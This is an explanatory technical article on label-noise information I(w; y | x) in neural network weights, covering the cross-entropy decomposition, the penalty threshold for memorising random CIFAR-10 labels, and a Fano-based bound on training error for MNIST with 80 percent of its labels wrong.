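# The information that weights hold about labels given inputs, I(w; y | x), as a measure of label memorisation and generalisation

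## What it means for weights to hold information about labels

A neural network that classifies images computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "ship". After training, the weights hold information about the examples, including their labels. The conditional mutual information I(w; y | x) measures how much the weights w reveal about the training labels y to someone who already has the training inputs x. It is zero if the inputs determine the labels. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, a network can reproduce them reliably only by storing information about them in its weights.

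Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, found a form of this quantity when decomposing the loss function that most classifiers minimise. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, used it to measure how far a network memorises wrong labels, and designed training methods to keep it low. They call it label-noise information, which can be shortened to "label information". Machine learning researchers use the word "memorise" for several phenomena. Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, mentions language models that repeat training text word for word and attacks that detect whether an example belonged to the training set. Label memorisation is a narrower term for fitting training labels that nobody could have predicted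 from the inputs.

### Networks that fit random labels

The subject became pressing when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained ordinary networks on standard image collections after replacing the labels with random ones. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, a small version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights fitted every random label. It classified 9.78 percent of test images correctly, which is chance level for ten classes. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network also fitted its training set perfectly, but it classified 85.75 percent of test images correctly. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 percent of random labels, even though nobody had tuned the training settings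 for the task.

The two CIFAR-10 runs shared an architecture, an optimiser and a training accuracy of 100 percent, so none of these can account for the 76-point difference in test accuracy. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error using the capacity of a model class, which is how flexibly its models can fit arbitrary data. A class that can fit random labels has so much capacity that the bound becomes useless. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, deep networks can still generalise, but bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak to show it. Newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the particular model that training selects, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that there is still no theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to good performance on new data.

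A measure that separates the two runs has to depend on the data as well as the network, as label information does. The weights must hold a lot of information about random labels to fit them, but little extra about true labels, because those mostly follow from the images.

### Training as a random map

Information theory deals with random variables, so we must treat both the labels and the weights as random. Learning theory usually treats the training set S = (x, y) this way, where x is the list of all inputs and y is the list of all labels. It assumes that the n examples are drawn independently from one distribution, so another draw could give different inputs and labels.

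The weights vary because the training set varies and because training is itself random. Achille and Soatto point to the randomness of the starting values and of the training steps. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore write the training algorithm as a conditional distribution, A(w | S), which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights w given a training set S. One run of training draws one setting from that distribution. A deterministic algorithm puts all the probability on a single setting. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, compare the training algorithm to a noisy communication channel whose input is the training set and whose output is the weights.

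Label information depends on variation across datasets, though this may seem artificial to an engineer who has one dataset and one file of weights. Achille and Soatto remark that the loss can be written without averaging over datasets when only one is given, but I(w; y | x) compares the weights that training produced with the weights it would have produced had the same inputs received other labels. It is therefore a property of the whole procedure, including the data source and the algorithm, and cannot be determined from one trained network. Achille and Soatto judge that even approximating their version is at least as difficult as fitting the model, which is why much of the work on the subject relies on bounds.

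The data distribution has an unknown parameter θ. Achille and Soatto treat θ as random too, while Harutyunyan and colleagues hold it fixed, and this difference affects the formulas. The definitions that follow also hold θ fixed.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable A measures how uncertain its value is:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log 1/p(a)

The sum runs over all possible values a. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The entropy of k possible outcomes is highest when they are equally likely, and it then equals log k.

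Conditional entropy, H(A | B), is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once B is known:

H(A | B) = Σ p(a, b) log 1/p(a | b)

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) uses playing cards to illustrate how information reduces uncertainty. The suit of a random card has an entropy of 2 bits. Learning that the card is red leaves two possible suits, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. On average, learning one variable can never increase the uncertainty about another, since one can always ignore what one has learned.

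The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log p(a)/q(a)

The KL divergence measures how poorly q describes outcomes that come from p. In Chodrow's example, a player believes that all four suits are equally common after someone has secretly removed the black cards. The divergence is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric. If a player expects only red cards but draws from a full deck, the divergence is infinite, because the player gave probability zero to cards that do turn up.

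Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

The colour of a card carries 1 bit about its suit, and its face value carries none. Mutual information also equals the KL divergence between the joint distribution of A and B and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It follows that it is symmetric, never negative, and zero only for independent variables. The conditional form measures the same drop for someone who already knows a third variable C:

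I(A; B | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | B, C)

Conditioning on a third variable can increase or decrease the information that one variable holds about another, as Chodrow notes, and both cases matter for labels. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and a learner stores each one reversed whenever the top left pixel of its image is dark, which happens in half of all images. The stored bits look like noise to someone without the images, but someone with the images can read every label. If the images instead determine the labels, someone who has the images learns nothing about the labels from the weights, however much someone without the images could learn from them.

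### Label information and its limits

Label noise, H(y | x), is the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the inputs are known. For a training set of n independent examples, it is n times the value for one example. The noise may come from careless annotators or from ambiguous inputs, such as a blurred digit. A label drawn uniformly from ten classes contributes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, while a label that the image fully determines contributes zero.

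A classifier f gives each possible label a probability, and the cross-entropy loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the labels in the data:

loss = −Σ log f(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

A classifier's loss on an example is 1 bit if it gives the recorded label a probability of one half, 2 bits if it gives one quarter, and zero if it is certain of that label. Its expected loss on new examples cannot be lower than the label noise, but its expected loss on its training examples can, because its weights depend on those examples' labels. In Achille and Soatto's decomposition, label information is the only term that lowers the loss.

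Label information is the part of the label noise that the weights remove:

I(w; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, w)

It cannot be negative, because learning w on top of x never adds uncertainty on average. Nor can it exceed H(y | x), because the entropy it subtracts, that of a discrete set of labels, is at least zero. So

0 ≤ I(w; y | x) ≤ H(y | x)

The information is at its lower limit exactly when the weights are independent of the labels given the inputs. It is at its upper limit when the weights and inputs together determine every label. An algorithm that always interpolates, meaning that its network reproduces every training label, including incorrect ones, reaches the upper limit because anyone with the weights and inputs can run the network to recover the labels.

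I(w; y | x) cannot exceed H(y | x), so it is zero when the inputs determine the labels. It is zero even for a program that stores its whole training set in a lookup table, although such a program memorises in the everyday sense.

### Three coin flips

Suppose a training set has three fixed, distinct inputs, each labelled 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. The eight possible sets of labels are equally likely, and the inputs give no information about which one came up, so the label noise is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

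One learner stores all three labels. Nothing remains uncertain, and the weights hold 3 − 0 = 3 bits.

Another stores only the majority label. If the majority label is 1, the labels were 111, 110, 101 or 011, each equally likely. These four possibilities leave 2 bits of uncertainty, and by symmetry the same is true if the majority label is 0. The weights therefore hold 3 − 2 = 1 bit of information about the labels.

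A third learner stores the first label but flips it with probability 0.1. The second and third labels remain wholly unknown, which accounts for 2 bits. The first label now matches the stored one with probability 0.9, and the uncertainty left in it is

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

The weights hold 3 − 2.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the labels, so a record that is right nine times in ten carries just over half the information of a perfect one. Calculating from the entropy of the weights gives the same answer. The stored value has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.469 bits of that come from the learner's random flipping, which leaves 0.531 bits.

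The last learner ignores the labels and may set its weights to a constant or to random numbers. All 3 bits of uncertainty about the labels remain, so its weights hold 0 bits of information about them.

| What the weights hold | Uncertainty left, in bits | Label information, in bits | Average training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labels | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| The majority label | 2 | 1 | 75% |
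| The first label, flipped with probability 0.1 | 2.469 | 0.531 | 63% |
| Nothing about the labels | 3 | 0 | 50% |

The last column assumes that each learner predicts from what it has stored and guesses otherwise. All four would score 50 percent on new coin flips, so any score above 50 percent in that column comes from label memorisation. The calculation does not depend on the number of weights. A network with a billion weights holds 1 bit if they encode only the majority label, and none if they are random.

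### Labels and inputs together

The weights can also hold information about the inputs. The mutual information between the weights and the whole training set, I(w; S), is the full information, and the chain rule of mutual information splits it in two:

I(w; S) = I(w; x) + I(w; y | x)

The first part, input information, measures how much the weights reveal about which inputs were in the training set. The second part, label information, measures how much the weights reveal about the labels beyond what those inputs already reveal.

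The order of the split matters because anything the inputs already imply about the labels counts as input information. In the coin example the inputs are fixed, so input information is zero and the full information equals the label information. If the inputs varied between training sets, a learner that copied the first image into its weights and ignored the labels would have positive input information but no label information.

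The two parts of I(w; S), I(w; x) and I(w; y | x), also differ in how large they can get. Hellström and colleagues note that mutual information is infinite when one continuous variable is a deterministic function of another. Deterministic training on real-valued inputs can therefore make I(w; x), and with it I(w; S), infinite, while label information never exceeds the label noise. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue for reducing label information first to improve generalisation.

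## A network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels: the decomposition of cross-entropy

A network can bring its cross-entropy loss close to zero even when its training labels are random. Achille and Soatto explain this by splitting the expected training loss into four terms. Only one of them, the information the weights hold about label noise, lowers the loss. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for information in the weights and looked for the penalty size at which the networks stop fitting random labels.

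### Deriving the four terms

In the derivation, the data parameter θ is random, with prior distribution p(θ). The training set S = (x, y) comes from p(x, y | θ), and the training algorithm draws the weights w from A(w | S), so the weights depend on θ only through the training set.

Two distributions over the training labels are easy to confuse. The network's own distribution, f(y | x, w), is the product of the probabilities that the network assigns to the individual labels, so anyone can compute it by running the network. The true conditional distribution, p(y | x, w), follows from the joint distribution of θ, S and w, and is unknown in practice. It describes what an ideal observer who knew the prior and the training algorithm would believe about the training labels after seeing the training inputs and the trained weights.

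Multiplying and dividing by p(y | x, w) inside the logarithm splits the expected loss in two:

E[−log f(y | x, w)] = E[−log p(y | x, w)] + E[log p(y | x, w)/f(y | x, w)]

= H(y | x, w) + E KL(p(y | x, w) ‖ f(y | x, w))

The entropy H(y | x, w) is the observer's remaining uncertainty about the labels. Learning θ as well would reduce it, on average, by an amount that is a conditional mutual information by definition:

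H(y | x, w) = H(y | x, θ, w) + I(θ; y | x, w)

The same definition takes the weights out of the entropy that is left:

H(y | x, θ, w) = H(y | x, θ) − I(y; w | x, θ)

Achille and Soatto's appendix has a slip here, printing H(θ, y | w) where H(y | x, w) belongs, but their result is correct. Substituting the last two lines into the first gives

expected loss = H(y | x, θ) + I(θ; y | x, w) + E KL(p(y | x, w) ‖ f(y | x, w)) − I(y; w | x, θ)

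Achille and Soatto call H(y | x, θ) the intrinsic error. It is the label noise that remains for someone who knows the data distribution exactly, and no training algorithm can change it.

The term I(θ; y | x, w) is called sufficiency, although a large value means that the weights are insufficient. It measures how much information the labels add about θ once the inputs and the weights are known. It is zero if the weights contain all the information about θ that the labels provide.

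The KL term, called efficiency, measures how far the network's predictions fall short of those an ideal observer could make from the same weights. The term is large if the weights encode every label in their last decimal places but the network outputs equal probabilities for all classes.

The subtracted term, I(y; w | x, θ), measures overfitting. It is the information that the weights hold about the labels beyond what the inputs and the data distribution already provide. This information can only be about chance details of the particular training set.

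### Why minimising the loss rewards memorisation

Suppose training has reduced the sufficiency and efficiency terms to zero. The weights then contain all the information about the data distribution that the labels could provide, and the network uses all of it. If the weights hold no label noise, the loss equals the intrinsic error. The loss can fall below that level only if I(y; w | x, θ) rises, which means the weights are storing label noise.

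Because the sufficiency and efficiency terms are never negative, the training loss also puts a floor under the amount of stored noise:

I(y; w | x, θ) ≥ H(y | x, θ) − expected loss

With ten equally likely random labels, the intrinsic error is log 10, or 2.30 nats per label. If a network's training loss is 0.30 nats per label, its weights must hold at least 2 nats of noise per label. If the loss on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images is practically zero, they must hold about 115,000 nats, or 166,000 bits. (Training error gives a similar bound, as the case of MNIST with 80 percent of its labels wrong will show.)

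The decomposition holds for every training algorithm, so it shows that storing noise lowers the loss, but not that gradient descent will store it. Zhang and colleagues found experimentally that gradient descent does. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on what a network can represent and also on the loss function, or more generally on the learning algorithm.

### The shorter form, and an error in its KL term

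If the data distribution is fixed, θ is a constant. A constant carries no information, so the sufficiency term vanishes, and conditioning on θ changes nothing in the other terms. This leaves

expected loss = H(y | x) − I(w; y | x) + E KL(p(y | x, w) ‖ f(y | x, w))

This result also follows without θ. The loss splits into H(y | x, w) and the KL term as before, and H(y | x, w) = H(y | x) − I(w; y | x) by the definition of label information.

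Harutyunyan and colleagues print the equation with p(y | x) in the KL term instead of p(y | x, w). Harutyunyan's thesis repeats this and describes the term as the network's distance from the true label distribution on the training inputs, so it is more than a typing error. (The thesis also has the average loss per example on the left and totals for the whole training set on the right, which leaves out a factor of n.)

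An example with one image and one coin-flip label shows that the printed equation is wrong. The label noise is 1 bit. Suppose the weights store the label, so the label information is also 1 bit, but the network doesn't use it and always gives each possible label probability one half. Its loss is then 1 bit. Given the weights, the true distribution p(y | x, w) puts all its probability on the stored label, so its KL divergence from the network's output is 1 bit, and the correct equation gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which matches the loss. The printed equation uses p(y | x) instead, which equals the network's output, so its KL term is zero and it gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

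The printed equation can also overstate the loss. If the network gives the stored label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.152 bits. The correct equation gives this value, but the printed one gives 0.737 bits. Its KL term measures how well the network would predict labels drawn afresh for the same images, whereas the training loss is measured on labels that the weights have already memorised. The two equations always agree if the weights hold no label information, because p(y | x, w) and p(y | x) are then the same.

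This matters for the remedy that the equation suggests, which is to cancel the negative term by adding I(w; y | x) to the loss. Harutyunyan and colleagues write that this leaves only the divergence of the network from p(y | x) to minimise. If that were right, the new loss would favour a network that predicts the true label distribution over one that memorises. With the correct KL term, the new loss is

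H(y | x) + E KL(p(y | x, w) ‖ f(y | x, w))

The KL term is zero for a network that predicts the true label distribution and stores no labels. It is also zero for a network that stores every label and predicts each with certainty, because an ideal observer with the same weights would be certain too. Favouring the first network requires a penalty on label information with a weight above 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues' theorem on training errors does not use the equation, and their training methods limit label information through the gradients instead.

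### Useful label information and stored noise

Not all label information is noise if θ is random. The weights of a good classifier reveal something about the training labels because they reveal how inputs and labels are related in general. To separate this from stored noise, one can apply the chain rule to I(w; y, θ | x) in both orders:

I(w; y, θ | x) = I(w; y | x) + I(w; θ | x, y)

I(w; y, θ | x) = I(w; θ | x) + I(w; y | x, θ)

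The term I(w; θ | x, y) is zero, because the weights depend on θ only through the training set. Equating the two lines gives

I(w; y | x) = I(w; θ | x) + I(w; y | x, θ)

The useful part, I(w; θ | x), is the information the weights hold about the data distribution beyond what the inputs provide. The noise part, I(w; y | x, θ), is the overfitting term of the decomposition. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) likewise divides stored label information into a task part and a noise part.

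Applying the chain rule again shows that the sufficiency term equals I(θ; y | x) − I(w; θ | x), the information the labels provide about θ minus the information the weights hold about it. Each extra nat in the weights therefore lowers the training cross-entropy by one nat, whether it is useful information or noise, provided that the network makes full use of it.

For example, three images show the same unfamiliar species, whose correct label θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An annotator labels each image independently and gets each label wrong with probability 0.1. The three labels have an entropy of 2.27 bits, of which 0.86 bits are information about θ and 1.41 bits are noise from the annotator's mistakes.

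| What the weights hold | Useful part, in bits | Noise part, in bits | Training loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labels | 0.86 | 1.41 | 0 |
| The majority label | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.31 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The majority label keeps 95 percent of the useful information and only 13 percent of the noise. Some noise remains because the annotator occasionally mislabels two or three of the images, which makes the majority wrong. The learner that stores all three labels holds an extra 1.27 bits, very little of which is useful, yet it has the lowest training loss.

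For the table, we assume that a network that stores all three labels predicts them with certainty, and that a network that stores none gives each label a probability of one half. We also assume that the majority learner's network gives the stored label a probability of 0.91, which is how often a training label matches the stored one. The four terms for the majority learner sum to 1.407 + 0.047 + 0.040 − 0.184, or about 1.31 bits. Its efficiency term cannot reach zero because at most one of the three labels can differ from the majority, and a network that predicts each image's label separately cannot represent this constraint.

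If θ is fixed, the useful part is zero by definition and all label information counts as noise, because someone who already knows the data distribution cannot learn anything about it from the weights, however well the network has learned it. The short form of the decomposition uses label information with θ fixed.

Computing the split for the weights of a real network is impractical, but a network's predictions are easier to analyse. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained small networks on MNIST handwritten digits after corrupting some of the labels. They measured how much information the predictions carried about the true digit, and how much more they carried about the recorded label once the true digit was known. In 89 runs, this second quantity, which they call the memorisation term, rose as the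 networks fitted more of the wrong labels. It stayed near zero on held-out images with freshly drawn wrong labels.

In some of these runs, Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every training label with a wrong one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing, but the predictions still carried information about the true digit. A label that is always wrong is useful because it rules out one of the ten digits, whereas a label drawn at random from all ten classes provides no information about the true digit.

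### The penalty at which memorising stops paying

Since random labels are pure noise, one can calculate how large a penalty on label information has to be to prevent a network from fitting them. Suppose that we add β · I(w; y | x) to the loss, where β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The short form of the decomposition turns the total into

H(y | x) + E KL(p(y | x, w) ‖ f(y | x, w)) − (1 − β) · I(w; y | x)

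Storing more label information raises the total if β is above 1, and lowers it if β is below 1 and the network uses what it stores.

With ten equally likely random labels, memorising the whole training set lowers a network's loss from 2.30 nats per label to zero and raises its penalty from zero to β · 2.30 nats per label. At β = 1, the sum of loss and penalty is the same whether the network memorises every label or none.

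Nor does it help to compromise. If a network memorises a share m of the labels and predicts equal probabilities for the rest, its total per label is

(1 − m) · 2.30 + β · m · 2.30 = 2.30 · (1 − (1 − β) · m)

This is a straight line in m, so its minimum is at m = 1 when β is below 1 and at m = 0 when β is above 1. The theory predicts a sudden switch from memorising all the labels to memorising none at β = 1, regardless of the training set's size or the architecture. The prediction assumes that the network can store labels using the minimum amount of information and that training finds the best solution.

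True labels give a different result. In the example with the unfamiliar species, the totals are 2.27β bits for the learner that stores all three labels, 1.31 + β for the one that stores the majority, and 3 for the one that stores nothing. The learner that stores everything has the lowest total when β is below 1.03, the majority learner when β is between 1.03 and 1.69, and the learner that stores nothing when β is above 1.69. If the labels were coin flips, the majority learner would not have the lowest total at any value of β.

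The range in which learning without memorising is worthwhile widens with more data. Achille and Soatto point out that the information needed to describe θ is at most H(θ), a constant, whereas the information needed to memorise noisy labels grows in proportion to the number of examples. Learning the rule takes about as much information for a million images as for a thousand, but it improves the predictions for all of them.

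### Hinton and van Camp's coded message

Hinton and van Camp had already proposed penalising the information in a network's weights in their 1993 paper, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. In their setup, a sender has the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and the corrections needed to turn its outputs into the correct ones. The best network is the one with the shortest total message. Hinton and van Camp expected a network to generalise well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs.

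A weight specified to many decimal places takes a long message, so each weight is instead made noisy, with a Gaussian distribution Q whose mean and variance both change during training. The sender and receiver agree in advance on another Gaussian, P, for coding the weights. To transmit a weight, the sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from Q, and encodes that value using P. After reconstructing the correct outputs, the receiver can repeat the training, obtain the same Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver recovers these bits, they do not count towards the message length. The net message length for the weight is KL(Q ‖ P), which is small for a noisy weight whose distribution is close to P.

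This scheme also explains why the tie comes at β = 1. The penalised loss there resembles the length of Hinton and van Camp's message, with the cross-entropy as the length of the part that sends the corrections and the penalty as the length of the part that sends the weights. No code can transmit random ten-class labels in fewer than 2.30 nats each on average, so putting the labels in the weights instead of the corrections cannot shorten the message.

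Hinton and van Camp could calculate their training objective exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. In *Mathematics of Deep Learning*, Vidal, Bruna and colleagues (2017) credit them with the penalty and report that computing and optimising it seemed infeasible for larger networks until newer variational inference methods made it efficient. These methods, which Achille and Soatto use, fit an approximate distribution by gradient descent.

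### What Achille and Soatto could compute

Achille and Soatto could not penalise label information directly, since they had no way to compute it. They replaced it with a larger quantity, in three steps:

I(w; y | x, θ) ≤ I(w; S | θ) ≤ I(w; S) ≤ E KL(A(w | S) ‖ r(w))

The second quantity also includes information about the inputs, and the third also includes information about θ. The last compares the distribution of the trained weights with a reference distribution r(w) that the researcher picks. It exceeds the full information I(w; S) by the divergence between r and the average distribution of weights over all possible training sets, which nobody can calculate for a real network.

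To evaluate the last quantity, Achille and Soatto multiply each learned weight by a random factor whose logarithm has variance αᵢ. Training adjusts these variances along with the weights. As the reference, they use the log-uniform distribution, which has a density proportional to 1/|w| and therefore treats all scales of weight alike. The bound becomes

I(w; S) ≤ −½ Σ log αᵢ + C

A noisier weight holds less information, and quadrupling αᵢ for one weight lowers the bound by exactly 1 bit. Training balances this reduction against the harm that noise does to the predictions. Near a minimum of the loss, the best αᵢ is proportional to β, and it is larger for weights that can vary without much effect on the loss, so these weights contribute little to the bound.

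The constant C is arbitrary because the area under 1/|w| is infinite. No scaling can turn 1/|w| into a probability distribution, so the KL divergence from it is defined only up to an additive constant. Achille and Soatto drop C, since it has no effect on training. The resulting number has no absolute meaning, but two runs of the same network can still be compared because C cancels. They acknowledge that the arbitrary constant also makes the guarantee on test error that would normally come with such a bound vacuous in their case.

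*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) defines the information in the weights relative to a reference distribution that the researcher chooses. The reference that makes this information smallest on average gives the full information I(w; S). Using Gaussian distributions instead gives Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a network's output distribution is to small changes in its weights.

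### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Achille and Soatto's main experiment used a small version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They trained it for 360 epochs (passes through the data) on the central 28 × 28 pixels of CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels, and varied β and the number of training images. They wanted the penalty to be the main limit on memorisation, so they left out data augmentation, weight decay and other regularisers. For the same reason, they used large batches of 500 images to keep the randomness of gradient descent low.

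The network fitted the random labels when β was small and failed to fit them when β was large, with the boundary near β = 1 for training sets of various sizes. The published map of training accuracy interpolates between the trained networks, so it is better evidence for where the boundary lies than for exactly how sharp it is.

They then tested whether the boundary depends on the architecture by training the small AlexNet, an All-CNN (a network built from convolutional layers) and a ResNet (a network with shortcut connections between layers) on 10,000 images with random labels, for values of β between 0.01 and 100. Before β reached 1, all three went abruptly from fitting the labels completely to underfitting them. The ResNet's transition was sharp and close to β = 1.

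The transition should come at a value of β somewhat below 1. The calculation that puts it at 1 counts only label information in the penalty. Achille and Soatto argue that this equals the full information for random labels, but that is true only if the weights contain no information about the inputs. The penalty in the experiments was also an upper bound on the full information. Any excess increases the penalty for memorising. If storing a label adds c nats to the penalty term before multiplication by β, the tie moves to β = 2.30/c. The experiments therefore support the general prediction of an abrupt transition near 1, but they do not test the value precisely.

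In another experiment, Achille and Soatto measured how the information in the weights grows with the share of corrupted labels. They trained the small AlexNet on 30,000 images with β at 0.1, which is low enough for the network to fit any labels, and calculated the bound after training. The bound rose as they corrupted more of the labels, and was about 3 nats per training image higher with completely random labels than with uncorrupted ones.

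Achille and Soatto note that this is the same order of magnitude as the 2.30 nats in a random ten-class label, but it is about 30 percent more. The excess could be information about the images or slack in the bound. The weak penalty may also have contributed, since at β = 0.1 using fewer nats per label lowers the loss only slightly. If storing a label still took 3 nats near the transition, the tie would be at β = 0.77, which would fit the early transitions.

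The figure of 3 nats is a difference between two upper bounds. Subtracting one run from the other removes the arbitrary constant, but the two bounds may exceed the true values by different amounts, so the true increase in I(w; S) could be larger or smaller than 3 nats. The experiment also doesn't separate label information from input information. The figure of 2.30 nats of label information for each perfectly fitted random label comes from the theory, not from this measurement.

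At 2.30 nats per label, the labels for 30,000 images contain about 12 kilobytes of information. The small AlexNet has about 1.4 million weights, so it can store all the labels with less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

Achille and Soatto also trained the small AlexNet on the true CIFAR-10 labels. It still overfitted when β was below 1, but it now fitted the data without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1, as the argument about θ predicts. The information it needed levelled off as they added training images, whereas for random labels it grew linearly. Test accuracy improved with more images and was higher near β = 1.

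Achille and Soatto also compared the information penalty with the number of weights as a measure of complexity. When they widened an All-CNN, using ordinary weight decay and no information penalty, its test error on CIFAR-10 levelled off, whereas it would be expected to rise if extra weights caused overfitting. When they varied β instead, test error followed the classic U-shaped curve, high when the weights held too little or too much information and lower in between. The penalty in this experiment covers information about inputs as well as labels, so the curve cannot show how much of the overfitting came from memorised labels.

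## MNIST with 80 percent of its labels wrong: what training error says about stored labels

Harutyunyan and colleagues took 48,000 training images from MNIST and replaced each label, with probability 0.8, by one of the nine wrong digits chosen at random. If an image leaves no doubt about its digit, the recorded label is the true digit with probability 0.2 and each wrong digit with probability 0.8/9. The label noise per image is therefore

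0.2 · log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 · log₂(9/0.8) = 0.464 + 2.793 = 3.258 bits

A completely random label has 3.322 bits, so these labels are nearly as hard to predict.

In the CIFAR-10 case, the training loss gave a lower bound on the noise that the weights store. That bound becomes useless if the network gives even one recorded label zero probability, because the loss is then infinite. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved a bound based on the number of training errors instead.

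### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are k possible labels. Let eᵢ be 1 if the network predicts the i-th training label wrongly and 0 if it predicts it correctly. Then for every training algorithm,

E[Σ eᵢ] ≥ (H(y | x) − I(w; y | x) − Σ H(eᵢ)) / log(k − 1)

The left side is the expected number of training errors. Together, the first two terms on the right give the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the weights are known, and the third accounts for not knowing which predictions are wrong. If the labels are noisy and the weights hold little information about them, the network must make many training errors.

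The proof starts with Fano's inequality, which relates uncertainty to errors. Suppose someone has the network's prediction for one image and wants to know the recorded label. They first ask whether the prediction is right, which resolves an uncertainty of H(eᵢ). If it is wrong, k − 1 labels are left, and the uncertainty among them is at most log(k − 1). The network computes its prediction from the image and the weights, so

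H(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) ≤ H(eᵢ) + P(eᵢ = 1) · log(k − 1)

Next, we condition on all the images instead of just one. Extra knowledge cannot increase uncertainty on average, so

H(yᵢ | x, w) ≤ H(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The uncertainty about all the labels together is also no more than the sum of the uncertainties about each:

H(y | x, w) ≤ Σ H(yᵢ | x, w)

The two sides differ by the total correlation of the labels given the images and weights. It is never negative, and it is zero if the labels are independent once the images and weights are known.

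Finally, H(y | x, w) equals H(y | x) − I(w; y | x) by the definition of label information. Putting the steps together gives

H(y | x) − I(w; y | x) ≤ Σ H(eᵢ) + log(k − 1) · E[Σ eᵢ]

and rearranging gives the theorem.

### Binary labels

With two labels, log(k − 1) is zero, so the last step would divide by zero. The appendix of Harutyunyan and colleagues' paper excludes this case, but Harutyunyan's thesis states the theorem for two or more labels. The inequality before the division still holds and gives a useful bound.

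Let r be the expected share of training labels that the network gets wrong, and let h(r) be the entropy of an event with probability r. Entropy is a concave function, so the average of the H(eᵢ) is at most h(r). For binary labels this leaves

h(r) ≥ H(y | x)/n − I(w; y | x)/n

If the labels are coin flips and the weights hold no information about them, the right side is 1 bit and r must be one half. If the weights hold half a bit per label, r must lie between 11 and 89 percent. There is an upper limit because binary predictions that are nearly always wrong can be reversed, which makes them as informative as ones that are nearly always right.

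For more than two labels, the same substitution gives

h(r) + r · log(k − 1) ≥ H(y | x)/n − I(w; y | x)/n

Harutyunyan and colleagues find the smallest r that satisfies this numerically.

### The numbers for MNIST

If the weights hold no label information, the right side for ten labels is 3.258 bits. The left side equals this at r = 0.8, because h(0.8) + 0.8 · log₂ 9 is the entropy of the label noise. The left side increases with r up to r = 0.9, so no r below 0.8 satisfies the inequality, and the training error must be at least 80 percent.

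| Label information per image, in bits | Total for 48,000 images, in bits | Lowest possible training error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 48,000 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 96,000 | 18.1% |
| 3 | 144,000 | 2.6% |
| 3.258 | 156,000 | 0% |

Harutyunyan and colleagues give the first two error rates, and the others follow from the same calculation. A classifier that always names the true digit would have an error of exactly 80 percent on the recorded labels. Its weights would hold no information about those labels only if it knew what the digits look like without having learned it from them. A trained network has to learn this from the labels, so its weights will usually hold at least a little information about them.

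The last row holds without the theorem, because the label information of an interpolator always equals the label noise. For this training set, that is about 156,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. Nikolaou points out that every interpolator stores exactly this amount, however well it predicts new labels.

### Networks trained on these labels

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 512 units on this data. They compared their own method with two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (keeping the weights small). Their method updates the classifier using gradients that a second network predicts without the labels. They chose the strength of dropout and weight decay based on performance on validation images.

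With the paper's method, training accuracy stayed at about 20 percent, the share of correct labels, and the network predicted the true labels of validation images well. With dropout or weight decay, training accuracy soon rose above 20 percent and the networks did poorly on the validation images.

A network that holds no label information matches, on average, at most 20 percent of the recorded labels. With 48,000 labels, the standard deviation around that figure is about 0.2 percentage points, so a single run that reaches 25 percent is strong evidence of stored labels. At 50 percent training accuracy, the weights must hold at least 0.67 bits per image, or 32,000 bits in total.

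The training accuracy of 20 percent is weaker evidence that Harutyunyan and colleagues' method kept label information low. They did not measure I(w; y | x), and a network can hold a lot of label information while making many training errors, as the examples below show.

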